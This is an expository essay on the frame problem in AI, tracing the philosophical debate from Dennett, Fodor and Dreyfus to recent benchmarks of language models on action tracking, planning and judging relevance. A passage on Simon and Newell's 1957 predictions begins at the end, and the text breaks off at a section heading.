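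More knowledge would not save R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it has the correct probability of every effect: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the one about the bomb among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the old problem of induction, which concerns what one ought to believe given one's evidence.

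Minsky and Roger Schank had proposed storing knowledge in packages, one for each typical situation, which Minsky called "frames" and Schank "scripts". (Minsky's frames have nothing to do with frame axioms.) A robot with a package for making a snack would look for the bread and assume that the floor was solid. Dennett accepted that such programs often behaved sensibly. But when a situation departed from the stereotype in a way nobody had anticipated, they repeated a fixed routine, as some insects do, until a designer added a provision for that case. Seager adds in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that the method is circular, because sorting facts into packages by relevance already requires a way of telling what is relevant. Fodor (1985) dismissed the packages as "jumped-up habits" in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*.

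Dennett offered no solution, and he did not blame AI for the problem. He credited the field with discovering a difficulty that faces anyone who wants to explain thinking, and that philosophers had missed because they had always described what ideas do without asking how a mechanism could do it. McCarthy seems to have welcomed this. His notes on the paper, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), begin with the remark that it is always pleasant to find philosophers "in a helpful frame of mind".

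### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor was more pessimistic, and he was criticising a theory he had helped to develop. *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey, 2018) recounts his proposal that people think in a "language of thought" and his view that the mind is physical. He was sceptical about computational theories of central cognition, the part of the mind that does general thinking.

He did think that computation could explain perception, because perception uses only a limited store of information. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. The blink reflex has no access to that belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal after you have measured them. Fodor called such processes "encapsulated". Thinking,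 he argued, is not encapsulated, because it can use information from any subject. He developed the argument in books of 1983 and 2000 and an essay of 1987, and in outline it has six steps:

1. Anything a thinker knows may turn out to bear on whether a given belief is true. Scientists cannot rule out in advance that a fact about one subject will matter to a theory about another, and Fodor thought that ordinary reasoning is like science in this respect.
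2. Some of what makes a belief worth accepting depends on everything else the thinker believes. One example is how far the belief simplifies the whole set.
3. Computation, in the sense that symbolic AI relied on, works on the form of symbols, meaning which symbols there are and how they are arranged. Each step depends only on the few symbols it is working on.
4. A sentence has the same form in every set of beliefs, but it may be relevant in one set and irrelevant in another, or simplify one and complicate another. Its form alone therefore does not determine its relevance.
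5. A program could examine the whole set of beliefs every time, but that would take far too long. If it examines only a selection, it may leave out the belief that matters.
6. So computation of this kind cannot explain general reasoning.

The fifth step is the weakest. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second because it built an index beforehand. A program can therefore have access to everything without examining everything. The encyclopedia gives this example but argues that it does not answer Fodor's worry, since an index cannot explain how a reasoner would know that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up together. That is fair, but Fodor has then only identified an ability that nobody had explained, without proving that no computation could have it.

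In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, a reply to Fodor's 2000 book, Steven Pinker objected to the comparison with science in the first step. He pointed out that scientific knowledge is the work of a whole community over millennia. One person's common sense achieves much less, so the gap between people and computational models may be an illusion. This objection rightly lowers the standard a machine has to meet, but the problem remains, because someone with no scientific training can still get a battery away from a bomb.

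Others accepted that thinking draws on every subject and tried to describe a mechanism for it. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, suggests that sentences of ordinary language combine the results of many specialised parts of the mind. A "supposer" generates new sentences creatively, and people choose among them by the principles they already use to judge what others tell them. He argues that a brain or a machine could do this in a reasonable time.

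Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars made a related proposal in 2005, based on Baars's global workspace theory. According to the encyclopedia, they suggested that many specialist processes work at the same time, each on its own subject, and put their relevant contributions into a shared workspace whose contents change one step at a time. No central process then has to determine what is relevant. In Dennett's story, one process might track what is on the wagon and another might respond to explosives. Together they would put the bomb into the workspace, while the process for wall colours would contribute nothing.

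That would prevent R1D1's failure, since no single process has to go through all the implications in turn. But each specialist still needs a way to detect when its output is worth contributing and how urgent it is. The proposal divides the relevance problem into smaller ones that may be easier, but it is hard to tell without building the system whether they are easy enough.

### When to stop thinking

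Fodor called the practical side of the question "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The encyclopedia illustrates it with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its beliefs about the location of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not about the temperature of the room or the position of the teapot. Once it has found every belief that needs changing, it can safely apply the law of inertia to the rest, but the difficulty is knowing when it has found them all. It could look only at relevant facts, but what is relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now clear.

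Under Drew McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, the robot changes only its records of the cup and the cupboard. It does not look for a spoon, because its goal has nothing to do with spoons. If there is a spoon, the robot's records will be wrong, but McDermott pointed out that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player can see every piece on the board and still overlook the consequences of a move.

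People sometimes fail in this way. Dennett's example of a stupid creature, as opposed to an ignorant one, was someone who lights a match to look into a fuel tank. Seager found a real case on the Darwin Awards website, which collects foolish fatal accidents. A 35-year-old man was filling a gasoline tanker with water, a standard way of forcing out flammable vapour, and lit a cigarette lighter to see how high the water had risen. The story may have been embellished, but the mistake is believable, and the right conclusion required no difficult inference.

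These examples support a more general reply to Fodor based on bounded rationality, an idea associated with Herbert Simon. A reasoner with limited time and memory cannot consider everything, so it can reasonably use shortcuts and stop early, even if this causes some errors. On this view, R1D1 failed because its designers expected it to be more thorough than any person is.

Fodor replied, correctly, that human limits justify having a boundary but don't determine where to put it. A robot that considers a hundred facts and stops is no better off if they are the wrong hundred. However, if rationality is bounded, an explanation only has to account for a boundary that usually falls in a good place. Evolution or learning might produce one without anybody stating a principle. Seager defends one such proposal, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that emotions quickly direct people's attention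 to what matters. A person who is afraid of explosions will think of the bomb before the colour of the walls. Someone would still have to explain how people come to fear the right things.

### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia. Programmers justified it by observing that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor replied that this depends on which properties one counts, and he invented one as an example. A particle is a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on at that time. Whenever he switches it on or off, every particle in the universe gains or loses this property. If such properties count, some ordinary actions change an astronomical number of things.

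A single logical axiom can handle the example by stating that a particle is a fridgeon after an action if and only if the action switched the refrigerator on, or the refrigerator was already on and the action did not switch it off. Fodor's question was what entitles a programmer to count colour and position but not being a fridgeon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had asked a similar question about induction. He defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so what entitles anyone to predict that later emeralds will be green?

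Patrick Hayes, who had coined the term "frame problem" with McCarthy, thought Fodor had changed the subject. Gryz quotes him as writing that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". According to Seager, Hayes objected that Fodor was asking what to write in a notation, while AI researchers were looking for the notation itself. Hayes thought there were plenty of practical reasons to prefer "green" to "grue" when building a reasoner.

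Hayes was right about the problem he and McCarthy had posed, which was how to write things down concisely. But Seager has a good answer to the remark about practical reasons. The person who has those reasons has already picked out the useful categories and only needs to give them to the machine. A machine meant to cope with any situation would have to pick them out itself.

Gryz thinks that fridgeons add little to Dennett's question. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes more often than the state of Fodor's refrigerator. People ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost everything they do. On this reading, choosing the right properties is part of finding what is relevant. That seems correct, and it makes the example less alarming, because a robot can ignore fridgeons without a general theory of which properties are real.

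### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

Dreyfus thought that any attempt to write rules for relevance would go on forever. Suppose a program needs to recognise two dots in a drawing as eyes. It can do so if it has already recognised the drawing as a face. But to recognise the face, it has to select features as relevant, which depends on a wider context, and so on. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". A defender of symbolic AI can answer that the regress stops, perhaps after a few levels. Dreyfus's side replied that symbolic programs had succeeded only in small, closed domains, where the designer had fixed in advance everything that could be relevant.

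Dreyfus concluded that people don't find what is relevant by applying rules to facts. According to Gryz, he accused AI of ignoring three features of intelligent behaviour. Most everyday activity depends on skill, or knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. Having a body is part of being able to respond to new situations. And people act in situations where things already matter to them. A cook who reaches for a hot pan does not search a list of facts about the kitchen for the ones that concern heat. On this view, people never face the frame problem, and it will disappear when researchers adopt a better model of intelligence. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) summarises the diagnosis as the claim that the problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

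From the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning about a stored description of the world. Wheeler saw this work as a model of the right approach. Dreyfus agreed only in part. He wrote that the early robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changing significance. He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience shapes stable patterns of activity that classify possible responses.

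Dreyfus held that familiarity with how things behave lets people step back and figure out what is relevant, but, as the encyclopedia points out, he didn't explain how. The regress argument is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes the program must settle the wider context first. The program could instead treat the dots as evidence for a face and the face as evidence that the dots are eyes, so that both readings become more certain together. Wheeler proposed a similar system, in which large numbers of parts partly determine one another.

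### Would neural networks escape?

All these arguments were aimed at programs that store knowledge as sentences. A neural network has no list of sentences to go through, so it cannot fail in quite the way R1D1 did. In 1984 some people already hoped that computers with many processors working in parallel, as the brain does, would make the frame problem manageable. Dennett found the idea tempting but thought most of the optimistic claims were hand-waving.

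The encyclopedia cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the frame problem arises for neural networks too, so switching to them would not be enough to solve it. This view is worth taking seriously because a network has to respond to the location of the bomb and ignore the colour of the walls, even in a room unlike any in its training examples. Spreading knowledge across millions of weights does not by itself guarantee this, but training might still achieve it, so the question for neural networks was always largely one for experiment.

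Seager gives an example in which training had not achieved it. An image-recognition network correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, foxes, bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. After researchers made almost invisible changes to the pictures, the network labelled all five as a boletus mushroom. It was relying on details that people would consider irrelevant. The researchers had designed the changes to cause these errors, so the result does not show how often such a network fails on ordinary pictures. Seager also cites mistakes by GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that much more capable models have since replaced.

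His account of a fatal crash in 2018 shows how misjudging relevance in either direction can cause harm. At the last second, the software in an Uber test car called for emergency braking as a woman walked her bicycle across the road. But that function had been switched off because it often engaged without good reason; a plastic bag on the road might have triggered it. The safety driver was distracted, and the car killed the woman.

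### Results that would count

Dennett came closest to naming a test with his example of making a midnight snack, which requires knowing many facts too obvious to mention, such as that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. He wanted a snack-making robot to be "surprised" by a trick plate, mayonnaise that had set like concrete, or a glass glued to the shelf. It should also change its plan on learning that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile. If a robot did this in unfamiliar kitchens, with tricks its designers had not prepared for, that would count strongly against his suspicion that the problem might be insoluble, while repeated failure would support it.

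But Dennett also asked how people solve the frame problem, and building a successful robot might not explain that. He coined the term "cognitive wheel" for a design that works but is very unlike anything in biology, as wheels are unlike legs. He suspected that all the solutions proposed at the time were cognitive wheels. Researchers would have to compare a successful machine's internal workings with the brain's to decide whether it was one too.

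Fodor's argument includes no such test. Its most reasonable testable version is that no program working on explicit sentences will select relevant knowledge from an unrestricted range of subjects as well as an ordinary person does, unless its designers make the selection for it. One such program that succeeded without that help would refute this version. Success by a neural network is harder to interpret. Digital computers run neural networks through simple local steps, so success would refute the claim that no computation can be sensitive to relevance in general. But it would leave open whether computation over sentence-like symbols explains human thought, the theory Fodor was attacking.

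The same symbolic program would refute Dreyfus's regress argument, but a neural network that learned relevance from examples would not. If that network had no body or practical concerns of its own, it would instead count against his claim that relevance depends on them. That claim would gain support if robots that learned through bodily practice could handle changes of context that bodiless systems could not. His comment on Brooks's robots provides part of a test, which is that a system must respond to changing significance. Unless a full test is agreed in advance, however, a defender could say that almost any successful system had finessed the problem.

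McDermott's reply and the appeal to bounded rationality both imply a comparison of error rates, which one could make by giving people and machines the same everyday tasks and counting the side-effects that each overlooks. McDermott would be right if sleeping-dog programs, working outside the small domains for which programmers had prepared them, overlooked no more than people did. Neither argument includes a rate or a set of tasks. A fair test of Shanahan and Baars's proposal would compare two systems with the same specialist processes, only one of which had a shared workspace. If the workspace made no difference, it would not be what solves the problem, and evidence from the brain would be needed to determine whether people use one.

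Hayes specified no result about relevance, because he denied that relevance was his subject. He cared whether a notation could express the effects of actions concisely, and Reiter's axioms did that for many cases. Fodor specified no result in his fridgeon argument either. Even if a robot made a thousand snacks without a mistake, he could still ask what justified leaving fridgeons out of its database.

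## How language models perform on the frame problem

A large language model generates text from a description of a situation, without keeping a list of fluents or applying frame axioms. Researchers therefore have to test whether its output correctly reflects what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Most have asked models what is true after a series of actions or asked them for a plan, and both tasks bear on the technical frame problem. Few have tested the relevance problem, which would require giving a model an untidy situation and checking whether it identifies the parts that matter.

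### What is true after nineteen actions

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on the technical frame problem, using eight small worlds from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In one world a robot arm stacks blocks, and in others trucks move crates or satellites take pictures. The researchers described each world and its starting state in English, listed 1, 10 or 19 actions, and asked models about the result. They got the correct answers from an answer set solver, the kind of software that made one solution to the problem, Reiter's frame default, practical.

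Accuracy, averaged over the models, varied with the kind of question:

- Fluent tracking (what is true of one object now?): 73.6%
- State tracking (what is true of everything now?): 65.6%
- Effects (what will one more action change?): 62.4%
- Executability (which actions are possible, or which was the first impossible one?): 58.7%
- Composite questions, which combine up to three of these kinds: 51.2%
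- Numerical questions, such as how many actions are possible: 33.2%

These averages overstate the models' ability, because almost two-thirds of the 3,498 test questions were true-or-false, and random guessing would get about half of those right. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest among the models tested on every question without extra training. When it had to list everything true of one object, it was right 88% of the time after one action, 82% after ten and 67% after nineteen.

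As the sequences got longer, accuracy stayed about the same for facts that an action changes directly, such as whether a robot is carrying a ball. It fell for facts that no action can change, such as whether two locations are connected. Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook these facts in a long sequence because no action mentions them. STRIPS keeps such facts in its database by default, but a language model is not guaranteed to retain them.

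The researchers also added ramifications, which are indirect effects of an action. In their version of the blocks world, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can make the lower one clear and stable, although neither effect is part of the description of lifting. Some chains of these effects were four levels deep. GPT-4o got none of the free-answer questions about ramifications right, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, got 18.4%.

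That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores for each sequence length imply that it represents 7 correct answers out of 38. On true-or-false questions about ramifications, o1-preview scored between 71% and 86%, depending on sequence length. People who marked the free-response answers by hand found that o1-preview identified most of the indirect effects but often left some out of its final list or made mistakes about what was false. Such errors would still be a serious problem for a robot that needs a complete picture of its surroundings. GPT-4o often made the more basic mistake of leaving out the derived properties altogether, although the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the well-known public versions of these worlds, which do not include those properties.

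One result suggests that much of the difficulty came from a lack of training on such questions. When the researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions of the same kinds, its average accuracy rose by about 34 points, to slightly above GPT-4o's. But the training questions came from the same eight worlds as the test, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other worlds.

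A year later, in *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tried to improve the scores without any training. They had a model extract the starting state, the actions and the question from the text. Then they called the model once for each action, gave it the current state and the rules of that world, and had it write out the new state of every object. In a final call, the model compared the question with the last state. With DeepSeek-V3, accuracy on the effects of actions rose from 52% to 100% in a world of vehicles and fuel, and accuracy on tracking fluents rose from 66% to 88% in the world of trucks and crates.

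The method's success depends on how reliably the model performs each step. If each update has a 99% chance of being entirely right, all nineteen will be right about 83% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 38%. This may be why the smaller GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the method than without it. Its score on the effects of actions among the trucks and crates, for example, dropped from 58% to 44%.

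Wu and Liu matched the remaining errors to three old problems. Sometimes the model changed an object that the action had not touched, or failed to change one that it had, which they connect with the frame problem. Sometimes it put a block on the table without marking the block that had been underneath it as clear, which is a case of the ramification problem. Sometimes it added a precondition of its own and judged a possible action impossible, which they relate to the qualification problem.

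The model's errors on Wu and Liu's prompts resemble the frame problem but differ in kind. McCarthy and Hayes had no compact description from which the right conclusion followed, whereas the model was given one and sometimes misapplied it. A more reliable model could make fewer of these errors without any new idea about how to represent change.

Wu and Liu also found mistakes in the answer key of *ActionReasoningBench* and corrected the ones they noticed. Some of the failures reported in 2024 may therefore have been correct answers, and Wu and Liu's scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Their scores also don't replace the 18.4%, because their last step returns only "true" or "false". All the models in both studies date from 2024 and are several generations old. The newer evidence comes mostly from planning.

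### From "cannot plan" to 245 tasks out of 360

Planning is harder than tracking because the model has to choose the actions as well as work out their results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) traces early negative assessments of language models' planning to a 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, who used a benchmark called PlanBench. They argued that language models cannot simulate how actions change a state and instead retrieve something that roughly resembles a plan. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues added that models could help a planner but could not produce correct plans alone, because they had no internal model of the world. PlanBench's blocks problems were small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 steps.

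*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models on 93 planning tasks, and the best two solved 63.4% of them. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches through possible action sequences, solved all but two. The language models did well at stacking blocks and running an elevator, but badly at controlling a robot bartender that can hold only one thing at a time and must clean each glass before filling it.

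*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) overturned it. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight worlds from the 2023 planning competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some tasks were much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools. A separate program checked every step, and a plan with any invalid step counted as a failure. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task.

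The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, so that "drive" or "truck" became meaningless letters. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it takes away any help that a language model gets from knowing what trucks do. In the version revised in 2026, the numbers of tasks solved out of 360 were:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
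| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The best language models in this table can plan, but it is less clear that they plan better than classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four worlds and lost to it in the other four, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, it solved 16 tasks about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the best of the three classical planners for each world, which can only be identified in hindsight, would have solved 253 tasks.

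Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the old puzzles behind the random strings: the blocks world, Transport, Floortile and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four. Its score fell by seven tasks in the worlds it recognised and by seven in those it didn't. If recognition explained the result, the score should have collapsed in the worlds it didn't recognise. In Transport it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that differences of a few tasks mean little.

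The models needed far more computing resources than the classical planners to get these results. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Random names also made Gemini 3.1 Pro write much longer chains of reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

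Long valid plans are good indirect evidence about the technical frame problem, because a 200-step plan fails if the model forgets at step 150 that one block has been sitting on another since the start. But a model can also choose a plan that makes forgetting less likely. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the goal from scratch. This produces a valid but wasteful plan, and leaves little to remember once the blocks are on the table. A test of memory for unchanged facts would have to rule out this strategy, for instance by limiting the number of steps.

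Later results on PlanBench are uneven. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used four of its task sets, two of them disguised. In the current version of the paper, Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved between 97% and 99% of each set, while GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49%. GPT-5.4's scores are weak evidence that its company's models still plan poorly, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and earlier model from the same company, averaged 77%. The settings or the marking may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores. Another language model marked each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, and it could have rejected a correct plan that took a different route.

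In the same study, success rose to between 90% and 100% when GPT-5.4 translated the English description into a formal one and a classical planner did the search. In these small worlds, the model chose the fluents and wrote down the effects of each action, which McCarthy's approach had always left to people. The planner handled what each action leaves unchanged.

### What the planning language already assumes

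Corrêa and colleagues gave the models tasks in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. A PDDL action lists what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. PDDL follows the STRIPS convention that everything else stays the same, so the law of inertia is built in. Their example is a "drive" action that moves a truck from one city to a connected one. Its description mentions only the truck's location, so a reader who knows the convention can conclude that the other trucks have not moved.

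People who write such descriptions also tend to design them so that actions have no ramifications, or indirect effects. When a truck drives from Paris to London, for example, the package inside goes too. The description usually records that the package is in the truck and gives it no location of its own until somebody unloads it, so driving has no indirect effect to overlook. Dennett's R1 would have managed well in such a world, because whoever described that world would have had to record what the bomb was in or on.

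The description also contains only facts that might matter, leaving out details such as the colour of the truck or the price of the package. One of the eight worlds, Childsnack, involves making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. It resembles Dennett's midnight snack, except that any surprises would have to be put in by the task's author. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 Childsnack tasks, while the best classical planner solved 31. The planning results are therefore evidence of accurate tracking and search within a closed description, but almost no evidence of progress on the relevance problem.

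A closed description can still contain many facts that don't matter to a particular goal. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on blocks tasks in which most of the blocks were irrelevant. The model had to find a few goal blocks among many towers and stack them in a given order. It received the position of every block in a shuffled list, so facts about the same tower were scattered among facts about others. In the hardest series, the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks all increased together. Gemini kept finding shortest plans until the product of the three reached about 40,000, and then began to fail often. A task with 70 towers up to 40 blocks high and 15 goal blocks would be about that size, and at least 55 of its towers would be irrelevant.

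The researchers also disguised the tasks as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini then made errors earlier but sometimes solved even larger tasks. So it was not relying only on what it had read about blocks.

Some of the study's other claims need more caution. As the number of goal blocks grew, the classical planners failed at about 25, while Gemini found shortest plans for tasks with over 100. But the planner that guarantees shortest plans had only 60 seconds per task. The paper also describes Gemini's successful plans in this series as strictly optimal. That is hard to reconcile with a later comparison in the paper, where Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks but only 21% optimally.

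Ignoring 55 towers is a real achievement. R2D1 would have failed at it, because it had to label every irrelevant fact before setting it aside. But in all these tasks, one simple rule determines what matters (a tower is relevant if it contains a goal block), and there was no such rule for the room with the bomb.

Irrelevant detail did cause trouble for older models. Wu and Liu's method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at state tracking from 80% to 53% in a world where a robot moves between locations. They think this happened because the starting state listed every connection between neighbouring places, most of which are irrelevant to any one move. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) lists distraction by irrelevant details among the limitations it attributes to how language models process text. Gemini's performance among the towers suggests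 that this limitation is not fixed.

### A walk to the library

Hardly anyone has tested a language model on the relevance problem as the philosophers meant it. Oka (2025) tried to do so with 13 models in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. Each model played a guide in a city where ten things were going on, including a car broken down in the street, mimosa blooming in the park, a shopping mall giving away ice cream, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and an inspection delaying trains. A visitor wanted to walk to the library, and the model had to decide which facts affected the route and which it could ignore, then suggest a way to go.

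In a second part of the test, construction had closed the path near the café, and the visitor now wanted to take a train to a museum after the library. A good answer has to recognize that the train delays, which were irrelevant when the visitor was only walking to the library, now matter. This is a small example of the changing significance that Dreyfus thought the early robots of the 1980s could not handle.

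Each model answered five times, and each answer was scored out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Among the small open models, the best reached 28 and Phi-1 scored zero every time.

These scores are hard to interpret. They come from one scenario, and Oka devised the six scoring criteria, which include "adaptability and flexibility" and "clarity and transparency of explanations". A fluent answer could score well on such criteria without selecting the right facts. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, though Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. No people took the test or checked the marks, so an ordinary tourist guide might score above or below 53.6.

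The scenario itself is flawed because it includes no map. It's impossible to tell whether the unstable building or the broken-down car is on the way to the library, so no route is correct and the marker could judge only whether the answer sounded sensible. The second part was also in the same prompt as the first, so a model had the information about the train journey before it began to answer and didn't need to revise anything.

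More importantly, Oka had already done most of the selecting. A real street contains thousands of facts, and the prompt listed only ten, including "an apartment building could collapse at any moment" and "mimosa flowers are in full bloom". R1D1's difficulty was that it had no short list that included the bomb. The study does show that the better models of early 2025 could sort a short list sensibly, which earlier symbolic programs could do only if a programmer had written rules for that kind of list.

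Computer-use tests, such as OSWorld 2.0, come closer to an open setting. The model works on a computer desktop, where much of what is on the screen is irrelevant to the task. The overall success rate would still be only a rough measure of how well the model judges relevance, because a model can also fail by misreading a button or clicking in the wrong place. To measure that judgment, someone would have to review the failures and count those in which the model could see the decisive fact but ignored it.

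### Solved, avoided or still there

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what this means for the relevance problem. Oka comes closest to claiming that learned models solve it, but she writes only that some of them "may be acquiring capacities sufficient to produce meaningful and stable responses". Her test can't support a stronger claim. A better argument for the same side starts from how these models work.

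A language model draws on two stores of information, which it treats differently. The first is its prompt. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every token before it and computes how much weight to give each. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this takes about five billion comparisons each time the mechanism runs, and it runs many times. Dennett and Fodor thought such an exhaustive search was hopeless, but modern chips are fast enough to make it work for a text of this length.

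The second store is what the model learned in training, which is spread across its weights. The model does not go through this store item by item, so producing the next word takes about the same amount of computation whether the weights encode a thousand facts about wagons or a million. All its training has shaped the calculation in advance, so it examines neither all its beliefs nor a selection of them, although Fodor assumed that a program must do one or the other. That removes the objection about time, but it doesn't guarantee that the bomb will influence the answer more than the wallpaper, and only tests can show how often it does.

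A language model's attention mechanism assigns a number to every part of the prompt. A large number for a word is a clue that the model is using it, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) warns that the numbers in any one layer of the network explain little about how the model reaches its output. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to alter its internal workings and see how its answers change.

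Other writers hold that the frame problem never arises for the right kind of system. Dreyfus made this claim about an AI based on Martin Heidegger's philosophy of practical involvement with the world. Physics World's *Why Artificial Intelligence Has Brought Scientists and Philosophers Together* quotes him as writing that such an AI "shows why it doesn't occur". This argument doesn't apply to language models, because they learn mostly from text and have none of the bodily skills that were supposed to make the problem disappear.

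Language models might also avoid the frame problem by inheriting people's judgments about what is relevant. People who write about moving a wagon mention what is on it and leave out the colour of the walls. A model trained on billions of such sentences may never have to make those choices itself. This argument parallels one in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that language models circumvent the related symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean something to the machine itself and not only to its users.

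If this version is right, models should fail where human writing provides no guidance. The planning studies come close to testing this. GPT-4.1 failed as predicted, solving 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings. Switching to random strings reduced GPT-5's successes by about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 14 of 245. Borrowed human judgement therefore explains some of what the strongest models do in closed worlds, but far from all of it. It may explain much more in open situations, where models encounter familiar kinds of things that people have usually written about.

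The third view is that the problem persists. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes the frame problem as an AI's inability to tell important factors from unimportant ones by itself, and treats it as unresolved "even now". This is not true in every case, since Gemini 3 Pro picked out the goal blocks among dozens of useless towers when nobody had marked which towers to ignore. The claim would be easier to defend if it were about reliability in the physical world, where a robot gets no list of facts.

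In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) doubt Dennett's original question because it assumes that a creature updates its picture of the world by revising its beliefs. They suggest that beliefs may be a tool of language with no influence on that updating. They still think that anyone who wants a machine to learn meanings for itself must deal with a contemporary form of the frame problem. In their account, an agent learns what a symbol means by experiencing the contexts in which it is relevant, and the agent's own goals determine what is relevant. A system without its own goals would then rely on others' judgements of relevance.

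That is close to Dreyfus's view, and the evidence so far counts against only the strong form of it. Gemini had no stake in the towers, but an explicit goal was enough for it to separate useful blocks from useless ones. Nobody has tested a case where the goal is vague and the model has to infer what the person cares about, as Oka's guide would if the visitor had mentioned a bad knee.

Errors alone can't establish that language models still face the frame problem. Millière and Buckner point out that a system may score well by using a different process from the one the test was meant to measure, and that it may fail because of limited memory or attention even though it has the ability being tested. We routinely make this allowance for people. When McDermott's novice chess player overlooks a consequence of a move, nobody concludes that the novice has no sense of relevance.

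A fair test would compare models with people, as McDermott's argument requires, and vary the situations. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard puzzles about what other people believe, but its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made minor changes to the puzzles. Gryz's variations on the bomb story could test judgments of relevance in the same way, since the bomb matters in only some of them. A model that had only learned to mention bombs would give the same warning every time.

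## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contains four predictions for the following ten years. Two came true about thirty years late, the one about music has probably come true since, and the one about psychology has not.

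Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions such as how to schedule a factory. In the extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, Simon told his audience that their methods worked only for "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy has a different kind of problem, because he is looking for words and has no formula for a good policy. Simon thought that computers could now begin on such problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. He predicted that by November 1967:

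- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

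He also claimed that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this.

### What the predictions rested on

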